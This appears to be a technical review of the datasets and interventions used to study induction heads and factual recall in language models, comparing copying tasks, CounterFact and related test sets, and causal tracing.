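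*APP* (2025), a study of faster path patching, uses a more tightly matched version with names that each split into exactly two tokens. The clean prompt is "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", which the model should continue with "aire". The corrupted prompt ends in "There Tr", the start of "Tristan", and the metric is the logit of "aire" minus the logit of "istan". But this pair changes the token the model has to complete and keeps the earlier name the same. A model that had only learned which endings usually follow "Cl" and "Tr" would also show a large difference between the two prompts. The Dursley and Durston pair avoids this by changing only the earlier name.

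*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that heads found on random tokens also perform induction on ordinary text. The study used synthetic sequences to find a circuit of four induction heads in OLMoE, an openly released language model. It then removed those heads while the model processed OpenWebText and measured the effect only at positions where induction would give the right answer. Removing them damaged the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and damaged the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. In Pythia 410M, removing heads found in the same way also made predictions worse at such positions. These results show that the heads contribute to induction on real text, but the four heads may not do all of it, because the synthetic sequences would have missed any heads that respond only to natural text.

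### Literal Sequence Copying

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used random tokens, as in the original test, but measured the model's answers instead of its attention heads. In their Literal Sequence Copying task, the model reads a random pattern such as A B C D, then unrelated random tokens, then A B C, and must answer D. They varied the lengths of the pattern and the gap, and counted an answer as correct only if D was the model's top choice among all tokens. Each setting had 1,000 prompts, made mostly of common words.

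With ten tokens before the answer and a gap of ten, Pythia models with 70 million parameters were right 4.8 percent of the time, those with 160 million 51.8 percent, and those with 410 million 99.3 percent. Larger models scored near 99 or 100 percent. None of the models could have memorised these sequences, so the result confirms that language models learn a general ability to copy. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this ability appeared between training steps 512 and 1,000, about when induction heads form in Pythia models.

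A second version of the task inserts random filler into the pattern. The prompt contains A B C, filler, X and the answer, followed later by A B C, different filler and X. The model must then predict the answer. With ten tokens of filler inside a ten-token pattern, accuracy fell from 99.9 to 70.7 percent in Pythia 12B and from 100 to 93.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model, it fell to 73.0 percent.

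That drop is hard to explain with the textbook induction head, which looks up the last occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The token just before the answer, X, is the same both times, so such a head would still be right. The models must depend partly on longer matches, or on other heads that the filler disrupts. The first explanation fits the earlier evidence that some induction heads match several recent tokens.

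Niu and colleagues also replaced the common words with tokens from different parts of the vocabulary. They used a token's number in the vocabulary as a rough measure of its rarity, because vocabularies are usually built by adding common character sequences first. Models of every size were less accurate on rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.76 in Pythia 12B. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed.

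Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim by Olsson and colleagues that models complete such patterns "regardless of what A and B are". They conclude that copying is neither memorisation nor a strict symbolic rule. The evidence against memorisation is strong, but the second conclusion is less certain, because a head could apply one fixed rule and still fail more often on rare tokens if the model has learned poor vectors for them. Accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, so testing them would require comparing the circuits on common and rare tokens. The result also exposes a gap in the standard test. Olsson and colleagues left the rarest tokens out of their random sequences, as did several later studies, so prefix-matching scores provide little information about the tokens on which copying is weakest.

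Another task tests a different skill, copying by position. Each example is a list of four random tokens followed by a repeat of the token at a fixed position in the list. Pythia 12B was right 77.8 percent of the time when the answer was the first token and 90.1 percent when it was the last, but only 22.4 and 29.7 percent for the two in the middle.

### Several earlier matches

Literal Sequence Copying has one right answer, but in ordinary text a token has often appeared several times with a different token after it each time. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, reproduced this situation with a randomly chosen "anchor" token. It appears 3 to 40 times, each time followed by a run of random tokens, and then once more at the end of the prompt. They recorded the probability the model gave to each token that had directly followed the anchor. They averaged the results over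 5,000 random prompts per setting so that no position benefited from having a more popular token in it.

All seven models tested favoured the anchor's successors over the other random tokens, but not every successor equally. Mistral favoured later ones and Falcon-Mamba earlier ones. Gemma's preference moved from the middle of the prompt towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. A score that averages attention over a sequence repeated in full would not show these patterns.

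Three of the seven are state-space or recurrent models, which carry forward a fixed-size compressed state instead of relying on attention to every earlier token. These three also favoured the successors, so performance on a copying task is not enough to show that a model has induction heads.

In a second experiment, each prompt contains five three-token episodes, separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode has its own first token, then an anchor token shared by all five, then its own target. The prompt ends with the first two tokens of one episode, so a model must match both to identify the correct target, because the anchor alone fits all five. Most models gave the correct target the highest probability, though the other four targets often got some too. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did less well, especially when the tested episode was near the end of the prompt. Bajaj and colleagues' summary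 says retrieval is weakest for episodes in the middle of the prompt, but their detailed results for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma are closer to a steady preference for recent episodes.

They then removed the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores from each of the four transformers. In 13 of the 16 cases, this reduced the successors' probability more than removing the same number of random heads did. The median difference was only 0.000035, but the probabilities were also small. In Llama, each successor started at about 0.0008, and removing 100 heads reduced this by roughly a quarter. The rest must come from heads with lower scores or from something else in the model.

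Removing a small share of hidden dimensions from the state-space and recurrent models had a similar effect. When Bajaj and colleagues removed the 5 percent that most influenced the correct answer, Mamba lost 98 percent of its preference for successors, compared with 6 percent when they removed random dimensions. The results were erratic at 1 percent, where removing random dimensions from RecurrentGemma and Falcon-Mamba had a larger effect than removing the chosen ones.

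### Few-shot prompts without induction heads

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new question. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested how much models rely on heads with high prefix-matching scores when answering such prompts. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by this score on repeated random tokens, then removed the top 1 or 3 percent (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) by mean ablation. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

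In three tasks, the model must answer "Foo" if a row of letters follows a pattern and "Bar" if it is random. The patterns are repetition (A B A B), recursion (A B B B) and centre-embedding (G L O L G). The word tasks use pairs of words from unrelated categories. For example, a fruit and an animal might be labelled "Foo", and a piece of furniture and a profession "Bar". The pair in the question never appears in the examples. The labels have no meaning of their own, so the model can only learn them from the prompt.

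The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent, with 10 examples in the two-label tasks and 20 in the four-label ones. Guessing would give about 50 and 25 percent, respectively.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
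| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs 1, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs 2, two labels | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 81.3 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 68.6 |

InternLM2-20B's scores fell less. Removing its top 3 percent of heads lowered them by 4.9 to 36.0 percentage points on the same tests, while removing random heads never lowered them by more than 5.8 points.

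For the "blocked" column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had earlier followed similar ones. In the word tasks, a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits, and a colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In Llama, this caused most of the accuracy loss seen when the heads were removed, so the heads' contribution depends largely on the induction pattern. In InternLM, blocking the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the heads did. Accuracy on the repetition task fell from 88.1 to 72.5 percent with the heads removed and to 61.2 percent with the pattern blocked, possibly because removal by mean ablation gives a head a neutral output, whereas a blocked head still attends to other tokens and may pass misleading information to later layers.

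These results show that the heads matter, but they are weaker evidence of what the heads do. The answer "Foo" is always somewhere in the prompt, so a model might recognise the pattern with one set of heads and retrieve the label with another. In that case, removing either set would reduce accuracy to chance.

Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much accuracy improved on ordinary classification tasks when the model was given ten examples instead of none. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1 percent of heads cut this benefit by 63.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. On the SST-2 sentiment task it cut the benefit by 113 percent, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing the top heads and removing random ones. They did not try blocking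 the induction pattern on these tasks.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt credit few-shot learning mainly to function-vector heads, which represent the demonstrated task. They found that removing these heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. This is compatible with Crosbie and Shutova's finding, also from few-shot tasks, that induction heads matter more than random heads. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their method can't rule out other mechanisms.

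Induction heads and function-vector heads may not be fully separate groups. Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores early in training later became function-vector heads, and Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether any of the heads they removed were both. Part of the older disagreement comes from the use of a different measure, the in-context learning score, which compares the loss at tokens 50 and 500. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads strongly affect this score, but that it doesn't track few-shot accuracy well. Evidence that induction heads improve the score therefore doesn't show that they drive few-shot learning.

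### Training with less reason to copy

Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed them to develop an ability. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) changed the training instead. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 40 billion tokens. For one model, called Hapax, they left a token out of the loss whenever the same pair of tokens had already appeared in the passage. If K M Q appears twice, the second M and the second Q don't count toward the loss. Hapax still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens.

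Hapax was much worse at copying than the ordinary model, with 66 percent lower accuracy on repeated random tokens. It also did worse on extractive tasks, where the model must pick its answer out of the prompt, scoring lower on 23 of the 24 with a statistically significant difference. In abstractive tasks, such as giving the capital of a new country after five examples, the answer is normally not in the prompt. Hapax did better on 13 of the 21 abstractive tasks with a significant difference. Its accuracy on capitals was 42.3 percent, compared with 29.6 percent for the ordinary model.

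Most of the tasks where Hapax did worse have few possible labels, such as sentiment, where it scored 15.8 percent and the ordinary model scored 64.1. Şahin and colleagues suspected that the ordinary model was copying labels from the examples, so they repeated the tests with examples that never contained the right answer. Hapax then did better on 24 of 25 tasks. This control penalizes copying too heavily, so the result of 13 out of 21 is the fairer comparison. If a sentiment task has only two labels, removing the correct one leaves five examples that all have the wrong one, and the ordinary model's score dropped to 2.8 percent, far below chance. On capitals, where answers rarely repeat, the control made almost no difference.

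Hapax still copies to some extent. Its ten strongest heads average 0.40 on prefix matching, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one scores close to 1. However, six of the ten lower the probability of the token they should be copying. Şahin and colleagues suggest that prefix matching arises easily once a model has previous-token heads, which are useful for other purposes. When they inserted the output of a trained layer containing such heads into an untrained model, the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

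A stricter version also left out tokens that only resembled an earlier pair, which excluded 52.5 percent of the training tokens. The resulting model's copying accuracy was 89 percent lower than the ordinary model's, but both models scored 29.6 percent on capitals. The stricter model did worse on most other abstractive tasks, perhaps because it had learned from less than half the text. The experiments show that abstractive ability can develop with far less copying than usual, but they do not show that it can develop with none. They also appear to use only one model of each kind, so the significance tests account for chance differences between questions but not between training runs.

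The loss results support Yin and Steinhardt's doubts about the in-context learning score. Hapax's score worsened during training until its loss was higher at token 500 than at token 50. But when Şahin and colleagues used only passages in which induction could predict neither token, Hapax did slightly better than the ordinary model. Much of the score therefore reflects verbatim repetition of earlier text.

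*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models a dedicated component for copying from the context. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with this component copied random tokens better than ordinary models did, even though only 4 of their heads scored above 0.3 on a 128-token induction test, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, at least when comparing different architectures.

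### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Another limitation of random tokens is that they don't form words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which work in parallel with them and copy whole words. Concept induction heads learn to attend to the last token of a word that the tokeniser has split into several.

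Token heads and concept heads can be separated with tasks that only one kind can do well. Copying nonsense tokens depends on the token heads because it requires the exact tokens, while translating a word depends on the concept heads because it requires the word's meaning. Removing the token heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is strong evidence for a second route, because a model with no other way to copy would have produced unrelated text.

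Ranking heads by prefix matching on random tokens favours token heads, so Crosbie and Shutova may have left many concept heads in place. This could partly explain why the effects of removal varied so much between tasks. The stricter model of Şahin and colleagues also fits this account. It could barely copy random tokens, but it translated single words into English better than the ordinary model in all but one of the languages tested.

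Token heads and concept heads may not be fully separate in every model. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their largest model that helped with translation and also scored highly on random tokens. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads may matter more for in-context learning in general, while token heads are vital for particular tasks. If so, repeated random tokens are a good test for token heads, the narrower of the two mechanisms.

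### The designs compared

| Design | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs in web text (Conmy and colleagues) | Edges the model needs at a repeat from edges it can do without | Copying from knowledge of common phrases |
| Names split into two tokens (*APP*) | Parts that respond to which name the model must complete from parts that don't | Copying from knowledge of common name endings |
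| Literal Sequence Copying (Niu and colleagues) | A general ability to copy from memorised text | One copying mechanism from another |
| Anchor with several successors (Bajaj and colleagues) | A preference for early or late matches from a preference for certain tokens | Attention from other ways of copying, unless researchers also remove components |
| Few-shot prompts with heads removed or blocked (Crosbie and Shutova) | High-scoring heads from random heads in the same layers | Recognising a pattern from fetching its label |
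| Repeated pairs left out of the loss (Şahin and colleagues) | Abilities that need a strong incentive to copy from those that don't | Abilities that need a little copying from those that need none |
| Nonsense tokens against translation (Feucht and colleagues) | Copying tokens from copying meanings | The two routes when a model repeats an ordinary word exactly |

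## How the factual-recall datasets were built

In a test of factual recall, the model must have learned the answer during training, and the answer must not appear in the prompt. Researchers therefore can't generate the prompts at random, as they can for induction tests, which use repeated random tokens because no model can have memorised them. Instead, they take facts from a database, turn each one into an unfinished sentence, and keep the sentences that a given model can complete.

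Many of the prompts in circuit studies began as entries in the database Wikidata, passed through two test sets called LAMA and ParaRel, and ended up in a third, CounterFact. Nobody designed these test sets for finding circuits, which explains some of their problems. The example below is a CounterFact record about the location of Virginia State Route 33.

### From database entry to unfinished sentence

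Wikidata stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Virginia State Route 33, located in, Virginia). T-REx, a dataset from 2018, contains Wikidata triples automatically matched with Wikipedia text that expresses them. The reported accuracy of the matching is 97.8 percent.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used these triples in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how much factual knowledge language models pick up in training. Their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), also draws on three other sources, but later work mostly used the T-REx part, which covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in total. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "iPod Touch is produced by ___". The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank, and its answer counted as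 correct if the right object came first.

Circuit datasets still follow two decisions made by Petroni and colleagues. They asked only for the object, not the subject or the relation, and they used only objects that are a single token. Longer answers would have required extra settings for generating and comparing sequences of tokens, which could have obscured what the model knew. Tokenisers split words differently, so an object may be one token for one model and three for another. They therefore used only tokens that all their models shared. *KAMEL*, a later knowledge test, points out that the single-token rule makes it difficult to compare models outside the original group.

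LAMA mainly suited models such as BERT, which fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. Some of LAMA's blanks come in the middle of a sentence, as in "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position". GPT-2 predicts each word from only the text before it, so it can't use "position" to fill the blank. Researchers therefore test left-to-right models only on LAMA templates with the blank at the end, as *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains. Factual-recall prompts for circuit work also stop just before the object.

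BERT-large ranked the right object first for 32.3 percent of the T-REx facts. Always choosing the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent, so a correct answer is not always good evidence that the model recalled the fact. Some prompts also contain the answer, such as "London Jazz Festival is located in". Others have several right answers, such as the prompt about Kenya's diplomatic relations. Kenya maintains relations with many countries, but the answer listed in LAMA is "Uganda".

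### Several wordings for each fact

With one template per relation, a wrong answer might mean only that the model handles that wording badly. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged this and described their scores as a lower bound on what models know. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, which provides several wordings for each relation. The dataset tests whether a model that completes "Homeland originally aired on" with one television network would name the same network after "Homeland premiered on".

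They left out three of LAMA's relations as poorly defined and collected templates for the other 38 in four steps:

1. They started with LAMA's template for the relation.
2. They added paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, keeping only those that were correct.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned suitable ones into templates.
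4. They wrote further paraphrases themselves.

Two more experts then corrected the templates and discarded any they could not agree on. This left 328 templates, between 2 and 20 for each relation. Graduate students judged whether pairs of templates meant the same thing, and 95.5 percent of their answers were yes. Elazar and colleagues tested models on 26,813 facts from T-REx, again with single-token objects.

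Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. For each relation, the models chose only from the objects that appear in its facts, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. BERT-large was right on 48.1 percent of facts with LAMA's wording. It was right with every wording on only 29.5 percent, and with at least one wording on 65.7 percent. These are averages over relations, but they imply that BERT-large got almost two fifths of the facts it answered correctly with LAMA's template wrong with at least one other template. A researcher who keeps only the facts a model gets right could therefore end up with very different samples depending on the wording.

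Larger models are less likely to change their answers when a fact is reworded, but they still do. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model was right on 75 percent of facts with the original wording and on 43 percent with every wording. They used a corrected version of ParaRel, limited to relations in which each subject should have only one object.

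Hagström and colleagues corrected the data by removing every subject that appeared more than once for the same relation. Some were exact duplicates, such as the Audi R8, which appeared twice because Wikidata has separate entries for the racing car and the sports car. Others had conflicting objects, such as the SNES-CD, a games console listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo. They also dropped the official-language relation, where 280 of 900 entries were duplicates. These changes reduced the number of facts from 23,097 to 21,830.

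They documented other problems but kept the affected facts. In nine relations, more than a fifth of the subjects share a word stem with the object, as in "Nokia N9" and "Nokia". In twelve, the list of possible answers contains overlapping terms, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" for a place of birth, although only one counts as correct. Some combinations of template and object produce awkward English, such as "Solar Mass is named after Sun". All three problems affected how consistently the models answered.

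### CounterFact, field by field

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built CounterFact from ParaRel to test model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. Earlier tests often used new answers that were already likely under the model. They wanted false statements that start with a low probability, so that a successful edit would be stronger evidence that the editing method works.

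The table shows the record for Virginia State Route 33. The subject, the two objects and the rewriting prompt are taken from *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026). The other entries are invented to show what kind of text each field contains.

| Field | Example | Purpose in a test of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Virginia State Route 33 | The thing whose fact the edit changes |
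| True object | Virginia | The answer before the edit |
| False object | Milan | The answer the edit should produce |
| Rewriting prompt | Virginia State Route 33 is located in | Shows whether the edit worked |
| Two paraphrase prompts | Virginia State Route 33 can be found in | Show whether it carries over to other wordings |
| Ten neighbourhood prompts | Shenandoah National Park is located in | Show whether other facts stayed the same |
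| Generation prompts | People who live along Virginia State Route 33 often | Show whether longer text fits the new fact |
| Reference texts | Wikipedia articles about places in Milan | Provide typical wording for comparison |

The rewriting and paraphrase prompts use ParaRel's templates. Meng and colleagues chose the false object by weighted random sampling from the facts that ParaRel lists for the same relation. For the neighbourhood prompts, they searched Wikidata for other subjects with the same true object. For the Eiffel Tower, whose true object is Paris, these might include the Louvre. They expected the model to represent these subjects similarly, so a careless edit to the Eiffel Tower's location would probably also change the model's answer for the Louvre.

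They wrote the generation prompts by hand for each relation. They report three prompts per record in their summary but ten in their description of how they built the dataset. The difference may come from deliberate repeats, which gave the model more than one chance to continue the same prompt.

CounterFact has 21,919 records, with 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. The average of 645 records per relation implies about 34 relations. Each object averages about 29 records, so many records share an answer. If a researcher finds a circuit on a random half of CounterFact and tests it on the other half, many of the answers will be the same. Success could then mean only that the circuit works for familiar answers, which is a weaker result than success on new ones. At ten per record, there would be 219,190 neighbourhood prompts if none were repeated, but the dataset summary lists only 82,650, so each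 one appears in between two and three records on average.

In CounterFact, a counterfactual is a false statement, such as the claim that the road is in Milan, whereas much of the research on cause and effect in models uses the word for a changed input, which this report calls a corrupted prompt. The false statement keeps the original prompt about the road and changes only the answer. CounterFact does not include corrupted prompts, so anyone who uses it for activation patching has to make them.

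Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject by adding random noise to the vectors of its tokens. Another option is to replace the subject with one that has a different true object. The neighbourhood prompts can't supply this replacement because their subjects share the original's true object. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in Paris, so swapping them leaves the right answer unchanged. These prompts could instead help a researcher check whether a component responds to one landmark or to anything in Paris.

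Lu and colleagues use the false object as the wrong answer in a logit difference, but it is not always a close match for the true object. For one road, the true object is Virginia, an American state, and the false object is Milan, an Italian city. A component that only recognises the road as American would raise the logit difference without recalling where the road is. Pairing Virginia with Ohio would cancel more of that effect.

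The subject's name in this record contains the answer, a problem that Hagström and colleagues also found in ParaRel. A model could complete the prompt by copying "Virginia", using the kind of mechanism that induction datasets are used to study. CounterFact appeared before the corrected ParaRel, and Meng and colleagues describe no step that removes visible answers or conflicting objects. If their sampling had paired the SNES-CD with Sony as the true object and Nintendo as the false one, the false object would also have been a correct answer in ParaRel.

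### Choosing facts the model knows

A researcher can't study how a model recalls a fact it doesn't know, so most studies filter CounterFact before using it. The first widely used selection has 1,000 prompts. Meng and colleagues made it for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They gave the model prompts made from CounterFact's facts and templates and let it write a continuation, always taking the most likely next token (greedy generation).
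2. They kept a continuation if it named the correct object before any other capitalised word.
3. They cut the text just before the object and used everything up to that point as the prompt.
4. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

Because of the third step, a prompt can contain words the model wrote. If GPT-2 XL continued "The Space Needle is in" with "downtown Seattle", the prompt would become "The Space Needle is in downtown". Such prompts suit the model because they end just before the point where it named the answer. But prompts from the same template can then differ in form, and an added word like "downtown" is itself a hint that the answer is a city.

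The model also gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0 percent, even though these facts are called "known". Because generation was greedy, that token was still the most likely one, though often by a modest margin. The rule about capitals is stricter for names than for ordinary nouns. For example, if the model wrote that Pierre Curie's field was "chemistry and physics", where the correct answer is physics, the rule would ignore the uncapitalized "chemistry", and the prompt would end with "chemistry and".

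Later studies usually apply more direct filters. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) kept only facts with single-token answers that the model completed correctly. Lu and colleagues required both the true and the false object to be single tokens, and a sufficient margin in the logit difference with and without noise on the subject.

The single-token condition favours common names, because single-token strings are mostly ones that appear often in text. It also makes the sample depend on the tokeniser. ParaRel's facts had already passed such a filter for BERT and similar models, but a newer model's tokeniser may split some of the same objects into several tokens.

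Keeping only correct answers also favours facts with common objects. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on facts whose objects appeared more often in its training text, but not on facts whose subjects did. Results on facts a model knows may therefore not apply to rare facts, which it might store or retrieve differently. The filter also keeps lucky guesses and answers copied from the subject's name, because it checks only whether an answer is correct.

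A weaker filter requires only that the model rate the true object as more likely than the false one. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL rated the false object as more likely in 22.2 percent of the 7,500 records on which Meng and colleagues tested it. The other 78 percent or so would pass this filter, including facts for which the model's top prediction was neither object. In the road example, a model that rated Virginia above Milan would pass even if its top prediction was "Ohio".

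A noise-based filter removes prompts whose answer barely depends on the subject, such as those the model can answer from the template alone. This is useful for patching, because restoring a component can reverse a drop in performance only if the noise caused one. However, researchers then test the intervention on facts it helped to select. Lu and colleagues selected eligible facts using a single random draw of noise for each one and used the same draw in the experiment, so a fact could enter the sample partly because its noise happened to be unusually damaging.

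Together, these conditions can remove a large part of CounterFact, and they remove different parts for different models. Lu and colleagues went through the records in the same random order for two models until they had 256 usable facts for each. This took 390 records for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (65.6 percent passed) and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B (44.1 percent passed).

A difference between the two models' circuits could therefore come from the models or from the facts. This is one reason Lu and colleagues treated the results as two separate case studies. Using only facts that every model knows would make the comparison fairer but the sample even less typical. Meng and colleagues did something close to this when they extended their work to GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped those on which the larger model predicted a different word, so the sample left out facts that only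 the larger models knew.

### Datasets made for studying mechanisms

Ortu and colleagues adapted CounterFact to test factual recall against copying from context. Each prompt states a false fact, then repeats the statement without its object, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model should answer "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies from the context. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the false object 96 percent of the time, even though it had completed all the original statements correctly.

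The source of the 10,000 prompts is less clear. Ortu and colleagues say they drew them from 219,180 suitable samples, almost exactly ten times the number of CounterFact records. They may have counted ten neighbourhood prompts per record as separate facts. If so, the figure probably describes the pool before filtering, since GPT-2 small is unlikely to have completed every prompt correctly.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) built a broader dataset for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, which tested whether a linear function can turn a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the object. The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 subject-object pairs. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, such as a country's capital or a landmark's location. The others cover common sense, word forms and social biases, such as the gender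 people associate with an occupation.

The set has templates for each relation but no fixed corrupted prompts. A researcher can make one by swapping in another subject from the same relation. For example, "The capital of Germany is" might be paired with "The capital of France is". The two subjects must have different objects, which rules out many prompt pairs in relations with few possible answers. Some relations have a few dozen subject-object pairs and others have hundreds, so an average over all of them mostly reflects the largest relations.

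*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used these pairs on five models, but compared each prompt with and without irrelevant text in front of it. For example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Both prompts have the same answer, so comparing them can show how distracting text interferes with recall, but not which components distinguish Germany from France.

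To compare ways of corrupting a prompt in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) selected 145 pairs of closely matched prompts from those of Meng and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair have the same form but different subjects and answers, and each can serve as the corrupted version of the other. The subjects also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, patching by position would mix up parts of the sentence. For example, if one subject had three tokens and the other four, the last token of the first would line up with the third token of the second.

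Matching subjects gives the experimenter more control but reduces the number of usable facts, because every subject needs a partner of the same length with a different answer. A set of 145 pairs is enough to compare methods on average, but it has few examples of any one relation, so it is poorly suited to testing whether different relations use different circuits.

In contrast, Hanna and colleagues' Capital-Country task, the source of the Tirana and Brasilia prompts, covers only one relation. The wrong answer is another country, which avoids the mismatch between Virginia and Milan.

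A circuit found on this task may be specific to capitals. Because both prompts contain the words "the capital of", comparing them also can't reveal the components that read the relation. The number of countries limits the size of the dataset. A few capitals contain the name of their country, so a model could complete "Mexico City, the capital of" by copying the first word. To study recall alone, researchers would need to exclude such cases or check them separately.

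Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed *RAVEL* to test whether an interpretability method can separate several facts about the same entity. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of these five types has at least 500 entities, four attributes and 50 prompt templates. For a city, the attributes include its country, continent and language.

Here the second prompt provides a value to insert instead of a way to remove information. Suppose a method identifies part of a model's representation of Tirana as holding its country. The researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part for Brasilia. The model should then output Brazil as Tirana's country but still give Albanian as its language. One score measures whether the chosen attribute changed, and another measures whether the other attributes stayed the same.

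This is a stricter test than changing one answer, because replacing the whole representation of Tirana would also change the country. But many attributes depend on each other. A model might work out a city's language from its country, so changing the country should change the language too. A method could then score low because of how the model works, even if it had found the right part of the representation. *RAVEL* also tests where a representation holds an attribute, not how a chain of components retrieves it, so a good score does not establish that the method has found a circuit.

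### Sizes, corrupted prompts and weaknesses

The table lists the versions described above. "None" in the fourth column means the dataset was made to test answers and has no corrupted prompts of its own.

| Dataset | Size | Relations | Corrupted prompt | Main weakness for circuit work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, T-REx part | 34,039 facts | 41 | None | One wording per relation, sometimes with the blank mid-sentence |
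| ParaRel | 26,813 facts, 328 templates | 38 | None | Duplicates and conflicting objects |
| Corrected ParaRel | 21,830 facts | 30 | None | Some subjects still contain the answer |
| CounterFact | 21,919 records | About 34 | None; researchers add noise or swap the subject | The false object may be a poor match for the true one |
| Known facts for GPT-2 XL | 1,000 prompts | Drawn from CounterFact | Noise on the subject | The model may have written part of the prompt |
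| CounterFact as filtered by Lu and colleagues | 256 facts per model | Drawn from CounterFact | Noise on the subject | Different facts for each model |
| "Redefine" prompts | 10,000 prompts | Drawn from CounterFact | None; a false statement comes before the question | Recall and copying are both active |
| Hernandez relations set | More than 10,000 pairs | 47, of which 26 are factual | None; researchers can swap the subject | Very uneven relation sizes |
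| Zhang and Nanda pairs | 145 pairs | Several | Another subject with the same number of tokens | Few examples of each relation |
| Capital-Country | 190 examples | 1 | Another capital | Can't reveal what reads the relation |
| *RAVEL* | At least 500 entities for each of 5 types | At least 4 attributes per type | Another entity, used to replace one attribute | Attributes can depend on each other |

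## Locating a fact: one set of prompts under different interventions

Researchers have used CounterFact prompts to work out where a model stores or retrieves a fact, and have reached different answers. The facts are similar across studies, but the researchers corrupt the prompts in different ways, restore different internal values and measure recovery differently.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues selected their 1,000 known facts to find out which parts of GPT-2 XL matter most when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is the noise-based variant of denoising. They added random noise only to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. They then restored one internal value to what it was in the clean run and recorded how much the probability of the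 correct token rose. They used ten draws of noise for each prompt and averaged the results over all the prompts.

They first restored the residual stream at one position after one layer. This had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the effect peaked around layer 15 of 48. The effect at the last prompt token is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from that position. For the peak at the last subject token, the main text reports a rise of 8.7 percentage points, while an appendix reports a rise from 8.47 to 15.0 percent, or about 6.5 points.

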